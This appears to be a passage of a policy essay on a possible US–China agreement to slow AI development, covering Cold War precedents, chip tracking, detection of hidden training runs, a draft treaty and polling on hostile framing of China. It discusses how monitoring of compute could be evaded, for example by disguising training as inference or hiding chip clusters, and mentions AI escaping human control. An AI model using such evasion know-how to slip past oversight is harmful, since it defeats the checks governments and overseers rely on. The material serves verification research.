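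NATO's 1979 decision is the precedent that best fits a policy of combining pressure with talks. NATO was willing to trade away the weapons it was about to deploy, and said from the beginning what it wanted in return. Under Reagan's simpler version, the Soviet Union could have prevented the whole deployment by scrapping its own missiles. Anthropic's policy differs in an important way, since Amodei has made no such offer about the export controls.

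## Where the Cold War comparison holds and where it fails

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is a closer Cold War precedent for American chip controls than NATO's missiles. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom to restrict exports of technology that could strengthen the Soviet military. They kept these restrictions while the United States negotiated SALT and the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union, so the approach Amodei wants, keeping chip controls while seeking an agreement with China, has been tried before.

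### The CoCom embargo

CoCom was an informal arrangement because some of its members didn't want to advertise that they discriminated against Soviet trade. Members met regularly in Paris and agreed on lists of goods not to sell to the Soviet bloc, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and advanced metalworking machines. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item that no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach the bloc's armed forces.

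Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, write that these exceptions rose to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance. Some State Department officials wanted to ease the embargo to encourage Soviet agreement on arms control. CoCom's other members objected to such political uses. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed them to restrict even ordinary personal computers.

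The Soviet Union signed arms treaties while CoCom's technology embargo was still in force, and stole technology it couldn't buy. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that they had helped cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. In 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. A Japanese and a Norwegian company had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets the milling machines to make them.

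ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* partly credits the Soviet bloc's economic isolation. Lind and Mastanduno think the embargo probably slowed the Soviet military, but that the main obstacle was a planned economy that couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. They consider China far better at using such technology. But Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost all its overseas compute, so chips seem harder to do without than their argument implies.

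CoCom is a weaker precedent for negotiating with China because the embargo and the arms treaties covered different things. SALT limited missiles, which the Soviet Union built in its own factories, and in 1972 it had more launchers than the United States. It could accept a freeze without worrying about what the West would sell it the following year. An AI agreement would probably limit compute, and the United States and its allies control much of China's supply. China would probably not consider an equal limit fair if they could still restrict how much compute it could buy. It therefore can't treat the chip controls as a separate dispute, the way the Soviet Union could treat CoCom.

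The overlap also gives the United States something to trade. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of H20 chips and chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for China relaxing its controls on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno object that such trades undermine the military purpose of the American controls, but the episode shows that both governments will bargain over them. China would find it harder to believe an American promise to stop adding restrictions. CoCom's lists grew because so much civilian technology had military uses, and the United States has widened its chip controls repeatedly since 2022.

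### A treaty without inspectors

In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*, a government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

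The Soviet leadership had secretly ordered a new biological weapons programme the year before. Smithson describes it in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, based on visits to 16 of its sites and interviews with more than 100 of its scientists. In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, a civilian organisation whose pharmaceutical and veterinary products hid its military work. The programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Its scientists engineered anthrax and plague to resist antibiotics, and military planners designated smallpox for long-range missiles.

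American intelligence badly misjudged Soviet intentions. In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons, which informed President Nixon's decision that year to give up America's own. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk because nobody had replaced a ventilation filter, and dozens of people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident, but confirmation came only after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025).

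The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China wants arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example for this argument. In 1987 Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar, five-year plan for more biological weapons and signed the INF Treaty, which allowed American inspections. His government carried out that treaty while breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. The comparison is imperfect because missiles are much easier to inspect than laboratories, but it suggests that inspections matter more than a government's general reputation for honesty.

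Inspections can also help an honest party prove it is keeping its word. Managers of the Soviet biological weapons programme told some of their scientists that the work was only a defence against an aggressive American programme. Nixon had ordered the American stockpile destroyed, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave the Soviet Union no right to inspect American laboratories. If the United States and China promised to slow AI research but had no way to check on each other, officials in either country who wanted to cheat could claim that the other side was already doing so.

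Cheating on an AI agreement might also bring a larger reward. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. But if AI is speeding up its own development, a country that secretly continued developing it for a year might gain a lead that the other could not close. Amodei thinks China might accept a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. But a government can oppose bioterrorism and still want such weapons for itself, so a promise to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would be easier to trust than a promise about its own laboratories.

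Inspectors can uncover biological weapons programmes even when they are hidden among civilian facilities, as UN teams did in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had just lost a war and was in a poor position to refuse inspections, unlike the United States or China. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have still not agreed on how to verify compliance, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) attributes the failure of earlier talks on inspections partly to disputes over commercial secrets and export controls. Both issues would probably cause trouble in talks on AI too.

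### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many include warnings that the two technologies differ. Some differences make an agreement harder, but others could help.

**Private ownership.** Governments could agree to destroy nuclear warheads because they owned them, but private companies own most leading AI models. Daley points out that AI labs, cloud providers and chipmakers would all have to help carry out an agreement while protecting different secrets. Companies can also lobby against a deal. However, a company can let outsiders scrutinize it without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. Overall, private ownership probably makes agreement harder, especially since American officials doubt that Chinese companies can refuse the Communist Party's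 demands.

Unlike missiles, AI has civilian uses, so a country that limits it may give up medical research and economic growth as well as military strength. One data centre can serve scientists, businesses and the armed forces, so inspectors can't simply count forbidden objects. Both problems make a broad limit on AI much harder than a limit on missiles. But civilian uses also give negotiators benefits to offer. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict non-members' access to key inputs.

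Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on suitable chips, whereas someone who steals the plans for a missile still has to build it. Daley therefore argues that inspectors must detect a forbidden training run before it ends, because afterwards the developer may have copied the model elsewhere. Easy copying also makes a lead less secure, which gives the leader a reason to want a deal. Hatz summarises a study in which Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects key AI ideas to leak about as fast as the project's secrets did, even under equally strict security. Rivals would then catch up quickly, leaving little time for Amodei's plan to use an American lead for safety work.

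Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a full nuclear test ban. AI capabilities change in months, and better algorithms can make a limit on training compute obsolete. This pace is a serious obstacle to a detailed treaty, but a simple warning system could start sooner. Daley thinks governments are most likely to agree to warn each other when neither can be sure that a lead will last. Fast, unpredictable progress could create that doubt, while the growing American lead that Anthropic wants would reduce it.

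**Trade.** The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of the trade of CoCom countries. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lind and Mastanduno, and produces most of the world's supply of several critical minerals. These ties make an embargo harder to maintain because allies lose more business and China can retaliate. They are probably useful for an agreement, since each government has more to offer the other and can punish a violation without using force.

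A larger nuclear arsenal could make a government feel safer, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to be careful, and even to help its rival be careful. This is the most hopeful difference from the Cold War for a US–China agreement.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that danger to a weapon's builder may not be enough to make it stop. The Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens, and the government covered it up and continued the programme. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist in the programme, died after pricking himself with a needle contaminated with Marburg virus. Two years later the Defence Ministry approved a more powerful strain, taken from his organs, for use as a weapon.

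An AI catastrophe could be much larger than either accident, and leaders might respond differently if they believed one was likely. But Hatz notes that governments don't yet agree on the risks of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expected governments to accept only checks that were less burdensome than those for nuclear weapons, because they considered AI security a low priority. Baker added that this could change as the dangers became more pressing, and the incidents of 2026 may have begun to shift governments' priorities.

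### How writers on AI use the comparison

Most of the scholars in Hatz's review don't call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. They use nuclear history for its concepts and warnings, and as a reason to take ambitious proposals seriously. In a study Hatz cites, Boudreaux and others conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that a rival won't consider an AI proposal fair if the proposal locks in one country's advantage.

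*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model, partly because its readers already understand nuclear deterrence, though it acknowledges that no analogy fully fits AI. The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. This is a good objection to limits on capabilities, which nobody can count like missiles, but a weaker one to limits on chips, which are physical objects.

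The Stimson Center, another American think tank, considers the US–Soviet agreements a poor model for relations with China because they came during détente and when the two arsenals were roughly equal. Those conditions held for SALT but not for the hotline or the test ban, so its warning applies better to a treaty limiting AI development than to modest measures such as an incident hotline.

In some ways the present rivalry is milder than the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno think China poses a more diffuse threat to America's allies than the Soviet Union did, and note that it does not directly threaten Germany or the Netherlands. They conclude that allies will be less willing to maintain export controls, but do not say that an agreement will be easier. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* says that everyone denies there is a new Cold War, but American export controls suggest otherwise.

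*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares American fears of losing to China with the "missile gap" of around 1960, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. Vagle argues that people who expect a slowdown to let China win misjudge China's capabilities. Chinese models are behind, but only by months on most estimates, so the United States has less room to slow down than the comparison suggests.

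Other critics object that Anthropic itself is reviving the Cold War. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June proposal for a coalition of democracies as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Shultz and Beijing made similar charges about the September plan.

The Cold War label fits the coalition and the chip controls, which closely resemble NATO and CoCom. The United States also negotiated with Moscow during the Cold War, and since September Amodei has wanted it to negotiate with Beijing. But he leaves less room for bargaining than American officials did in the 1970s, when they eased the embargo on Moscow during negotiations.

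## Whether a deal could be verified, and what chip controls do to it

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers by satellite. A US–China agreement to slow AI development would take more cooperation to verify. Each government would want to know how many advanced chips the other has and where they are, whether anyone is using them for a training run above an agreed size, and how much of the other country's AI research is done by AI. Inspectors can count chips, and a large training run uses enough power to leave some evidence. But from outside, it can be hard to tell whether a company's models are designing their successors or answering customers.

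### Finding the chips

The obvious first step in verifying a deal is a register of each country's AI chips and their locations, which inspectors could compare with the makers' sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is practical because so few companies are involved in making the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

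*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster could then contain at most about a million chips, which would still make it very large.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to register. Epoch AI estimates their number from indictments and press investigations, looking separately at how chips leave the legal trade and how many are for sale inside China. One case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. If so,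 a register would show that chips were missing but not where they went.

Checking where chips are might help verify a deal. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who with two colleagues had compared five kinds of location check. They thought only two were good enough: sending inspectors, and measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal timing always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspectors did.

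*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists the signal method among those that governments could introduce in about a year. The method shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and an owner can always leave a chip disconnected. Nvidia's trade association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill to require it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

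Governments can find the largest data centres without relying on features built into the chips. Researchers usually measure these sites in H100s, an Nvidia chip that draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts, plus transmission lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one of several methods. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect great difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious about sites that governments deliberately hide. It considers a site of 100,000 H100s difficult to conceal, but doesn't entirely rule it out.

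### Seeing what the chips are doing

Inspectors can watch the gates of a data centre they know about, as they did at missile plants under the INF Treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years. It also recommends pointing cameras at the chips, probably cameras installed by the inspectors, to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters any. Inspectors couldn't tell from either measure what the chips are calculating.

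The power a chip draws gives some indication of whether it is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from *inference* (running a finished model) and from other work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and an improved detector caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them. A developer hiding a training run would need only one disguise that works, however, and these results, though impressive, come from one chip in a laboratory, while a frontier training run uses many thousands.

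Measuring a whole site from outside would be less intrusive but less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that other kinds of computing can produce power readings that look like those from training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that chips already record about themselves. This adds little overhead, but inspectors would need secure hardware to be sure the owner hadn't altered the measurements.

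Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by requiring slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables can run existing models but can't easily train new ones. This could fail if someone invents a training method that tolerates slow connections.

The most precise approach is to rerun a sample of the work. The operator declares what its chips did, devices on the network cables record the traffic, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work and check whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes two early trials. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot on one rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including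 the failures. These are the developers' own accounts, and one rack is far smaller than a national network of data centres.

### Checking for AI that builds AI

Telling training from inference doesn't help much with recursive self-improvement, because a model that designs experiments or writes training code for its successor is doing inference. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They thought the second problem was less pressing because the models of August 2025 didn't seem good enough at research to matter. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty drafted now would have to address both the creation of new AIs and dangerous research by existing ones.

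*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, aimed at secret projects, declared laboratories, the use of declared chips and the wider spread of the technology. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, so the list is closer to a research agenda than a tested system. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when a group of them disappears from view. These methods will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

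Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has agreed to admit, probably come closest to solving the problem. They could see how much of a company's compute goes to AI research agents and whether staff start using a new model before a waiting period ends. But they can't see an undeclared laboratory. They also can't always tell what a model is capable of, because AI is advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test it, according to the *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors also work. Whistleblowers could report some of what evaluators miss, and Scher and colleagues propose offering them and their families asylum.

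### A complete treaty proposal

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty. It goes much further than Amodei wants, since it would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Its limits are on the total number of calculations in a training run:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times that.
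- Nobody could use more than 10²³ calculations to train an existing model further.
- Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each country would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find the big sites within days but to need up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

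An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would run the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. The council could order inspections of suspected sites, and a host country would have to allow up to 20 a year, each within 24 hours.

However, the council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, a weakness similar to one in the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data the technical body collects and letting them keep their own intelligence operations. Blocking an inspection would also alert the other country to a possible violation.

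A halt would be easier to check than the speed limit Amodei prefers, because any large training run would be a violation. Under a speed limit, large runs would continue in both countries, and inspectors would have to judge whether AI was speeding up the research too much. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead, which Amodei is unwilling to do.

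### How many hidden chips would matter?

Suppose China or the United States declares most of its chips but hides 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. One chip would need a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. A thousand chips working together would need 12 days. The table extends the calculation to a limit a hundred times higher:

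| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If the Chinese government kept 1 percent of them off the register, and they were as fast as H100s, a training run on those 4,500 chips could exceed the lower limit in under three days. Exceeding the higher limit would take almost nine months, which gives inspectors much more time to find the chips. Raising the limit therefore lets inspectors concentrate on large sites instead of having to find very small clusters, but it also permits stronger models.

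Breaking the lower limit wouldn't necessarily put a country that cheated ahead, because both countries would still have models that companies trained with far more compute before the treaty. To overtake those with a new model, it would probably need tens of thousands of hidden chips, and intelligence agencies have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large. Improving an existing model in secret would be easier, because a thousand chips could reach the 10²³ limit on further training in little more than a day.

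Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train today could be matched in 81 days on the same chips two years from now. Their proposed treaty therefore also bans some research, but a research ban is much harder to verify than a chip count.

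### Inspection and spying

Daley thinks better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. An inspector who measures how a data centre uses its chips also learns how quickly the country could switch them to military work. Even a series of routine reports about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government that fears this will offer less data, so its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access, which makes the first government more afraid.

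Daley's remedy is monitoring equipment that shows whether a country has kept the rule, reveals as little else as possible, and lets the inspected country check what it collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but not against a hostile state. Daley also argues that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable. Some group of chips will always be too small to find, and opponents of a treaty can say that this group is the one that matters.

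### How chip controls affect verification

Export controls make some of this verification easier. They limit the number of advanced chips in China, and so the size of any secret cluster. Licences, which the November 2026 rule extended, also leave records. Avellar argues that enforcing the controls would let governments test methods they may later need for an AI agreement.

The methods Congress is considering would need to be stricter to verify a treaty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version of Foster's bill that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, inspections are one of about four options and need only be periodic. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips out first, so a treaty would need visits at short notice. China would also be unlikely to accept the bill's location checks as verification, because American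 companies would learn about chips in other countries while China would learn nothing about the far larger number in American data centres.

The controls also lead to smuggling, which hides chips from inspectors. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. C4ADS, which looked at only six months of government records, says its findings almost certainly understate the smuggling. If Nvidia had sold those chips openly, inspectors could start from its invoices. But the controls also reduce the total number of chips in China, so inspectors would have fewer to track, though a larger share would be hidden.

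In the longer run, American sales records will be less useful if China makes its own chips, and inspectors would then need access to Chinese chip factories. The controls give China a reason to build those factories, but relaxing the controls might not stop it. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the decision to sell China H200s didn't appear to be changing its push for self-sufficiency in chips. Controls on chipmaking machines probably help verification more than controls on chips, because they keep Chinese production small without encouraging anyone to smuggle finished chips.

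Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls are outdated because they treat AI capability as a matter of hardware. If so, a treaty based on compute has the same problem.

Scher and colleagues would use the controls differently from Amodei. Under their treaty, member countries could normally buy AI chips from one another as long as the technical body tracked the chips, while non-members normally could not buy them. Sales of chipmaking machines would need both American and Chinese approval. China would therefore get chips in return for accepting inspections, and the United States could still refuse to sell it the machines.

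### The H20 episode

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who supposedly said Nvidia could already track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The official account in China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips.

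The regulator could cite those lawmakers' own proposals. Earlier that year, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper licence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they shouldn't have them.

The regulator cited a claim about Nvidia's technology in general, which isn't evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Chinese officials may also have wanted a reason to steer companies towards Chinese chips. But the fear had some basis, since American politicians had publicly discussed such features as a way to enforce restrictions on China. CAIS Action Fund, which supports Foster's bill, responds to worries about surveillance by saying that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may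 reassure American customers more than Chinese ones, because the authorities would be American and most of the diverted chips would be in China.

The episode supports Ding's warning that export controls could undermine the use of chips to verify an agreement. One method in Scher and colleagues' treaty is a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips. China would share control of the council, but the chips would still be American designs, so Chinese engineers would have to confirm that only the council could use the switch.

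Devices outside the chip, such as a power probe or a network recorder, might be easier to accept because engineers from both countries could build them and take them apart much more easily than a processor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly proposes putting simple verification hardware in each country's data centres and processing the results, without exposing secrets, in a separate data centre that both sides have checked. This approach would work on Chinese chips as well as American ones, and the United States could help develop it without relaxing export controls.

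### Objections to AI arms control

Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations about Anthropic's June proposal, lists five obstacles to AI arms control. Four come from Anthropic's own statement: the shortage of time, the ease of hiding training, the need to cover everyone at the frontier, and the need to control the chip supply chain.

Scher and colleagues expect reporting hardware that is secure against a capable state to take two to five years, so it might arrive too late for the one or two extra years Amodei hopes for. The best reply is that the two governments could start with cruder methods while engineers worked on the hardware. They could declare their largest data centres, let inspectors in, and install cameras and slower cables, all of which could be done sooner.

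Concealment is a serious problem for small clusters but less so for the large ones a cheat would need to build a model that beats the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They see this as a reason for a global treaty, though a couple of years might be enough for Amodei's purposes.

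Goldstein is right that an agreement depends on the chip supply chain. Verification is easier now because that supply chain is concentrated, but this advantage shrinks as China builds its own chip industry. That is a reason to start counting chips soon, before the two countries agree on any limit.

His fifth objection, which Anthropic didn't raise, is that China is unlikely to take part. He thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. But good verification would make China's motives matter less, because a government that signed only to slow the United States down would still have to open its own data centres to inspection.

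## What surveys and experiments show about hostile framing

Good verification lets governments make a deal without much trust, but American politicians would still have to want the deal and defend it to voters. Amodei's critics think his descriptions of China make that harder. Political scientists can test this kind of claim by giving randomly chosen people different descriptions of a rival and asking whether they would support working with it. Most of the relevant experiments are about Iran, trade or arms races in general, and they don't use Anthropic's words.

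### The study in the Straits Times letter

Lorenzo Falcucci's letter in The Straits Times doesn't name the study it cites, but the study is probably *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025), which closely matches the letter's description.

In October and November 2018, Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, and their main analysis covers 908 of them. Participants read that the heads of the American military and the CIA thought the United States needed Iran's help to defeat ISIS in Syria. They then read about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a security briefing. Half the participants read that the senator had previously said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances, while the other half read that he had said a "messianic apocalyptic cult" ran Iran and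 any agreement with it was like an agreement with the devil. Half of each group read that he was a Republican and half that he was a Democrat.

Participants then rated their support for cooperating with Iran from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). When the senator was a Republican, the average was 2.85 if he had only opposed cooperation and 2.45 if he had used the harsher language. The middle of the scale is 2.5, so the harsher language moved participants from leaning towards cooperation to being about evenly divided. The estimated chance that someone would strongly support cooperation fell from 20 to 9 percent. When the senator was a Democrat, the effect was a little over a third as large in the main statistical model.

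The senator had opposed cooperation in every version, so the comparison measures the effect of adding harsh language to a tough policy, which is close to the question about Amodei. It is also relevant to the defence that tough talk protects him from looking soft on China, because in the experiment the politician who had talked toughest had the most trouble winning people over to cooperation later.

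However, the harsher statement both insulted Iran and accused it of wanting to take over and destroy the Middle East, which is a reason not to make agreements with it. Ghosn and Bayram accept that this makes Iran look unreliable and say that was the purpose. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of calling Iran the devil from the effect of calling it dangerous. Amodei calls China dangerous but not the devil. The terms Falcucci objected to, such as "grave danger", are much milder than the senator's, and Amodei has said that he feels no animus towards China. His language would probably have a smaller effect than the senator's, at least from a single reading.

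Falcucci also worried that Amodei's emphasis on China might put off America's allies. Ghosn and Bayram expect their result to hold in other countries but tested only Americans.

### Tone, arms races and who is ahead

*Angry Rhetoric*, by Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo, comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. In its survey experiments about withdrawing from the World Trade Organization, angry, confrontational language reduced support for international cooperation whatever the substance of the complaint. This supports the critics who want Amodei to change his wording even if he keeps his policies. But many people have no firm opinion about the World Trade Organization, and tone may sway them less on China.

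The most relevant experiment on AI is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from about 2018. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, told all its American participants that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior national security official.
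- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The message about staying ahead made little difference to either answer. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the one quoting Hawking had no clear effect, although it carried the same warning about war. Because such similar messages had different results, the Musk result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

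GovAI found that a message about staying ahead of China didn't turn people against cooperation, which seems like good news for Anthropic. But everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so GovAI measured only the added effect of a nationalist message, not the effect of the arms race story itself.

GovAI also found that most people didn't treat competing and cooperating as opposites. On average, participants weakly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05. If people had seen the policies as alternatives, those who favoured one would have tended to reject the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix on the survey of 2,000 people, reports a correlation of −0.12 even among those who had read the Musk article.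 Many Americans would apparently see nothing odd in Anthropic wanting both, although the survey doesn't show that the two are compatible in practice.

Attitudes to cooperation may also depend on which country people think is rising. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), who ran parallel surveys in China and the United States, argue that citizens of a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation because they worry that the other side gains more. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, although the United States is ahead by nearly every estimate of the best models. If Nguyen and colleagues' argument carries over to AI, correcting this mistake might make Americans more willing to cooperate, even if their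 opinion of the Communist Party stayed the same.

### What Americans want from AI policy

Large majorities of Americans favour caution when a question doesn't mention China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in late September, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty percent said American companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down.

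Adding China to the question changes the answers, but by how much depends on the wording:

- *Careful or fast.* Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China".
- *Rules or the lead.* In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China. A majority chose the rules, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
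- *Slowing down and perhaps falling behind.* Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll from September. Although 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce that risk.

The Fox News question made caution easiest to support, because it didn't mention any disadvantage to the United States from being careful. Politico's question was closest to the choice in Amodei's plan, and its respondents were the most divided. Some of the difference could also come from the dates and samples, since Change Research polled only registered voters, five months before Amodei published his plan.

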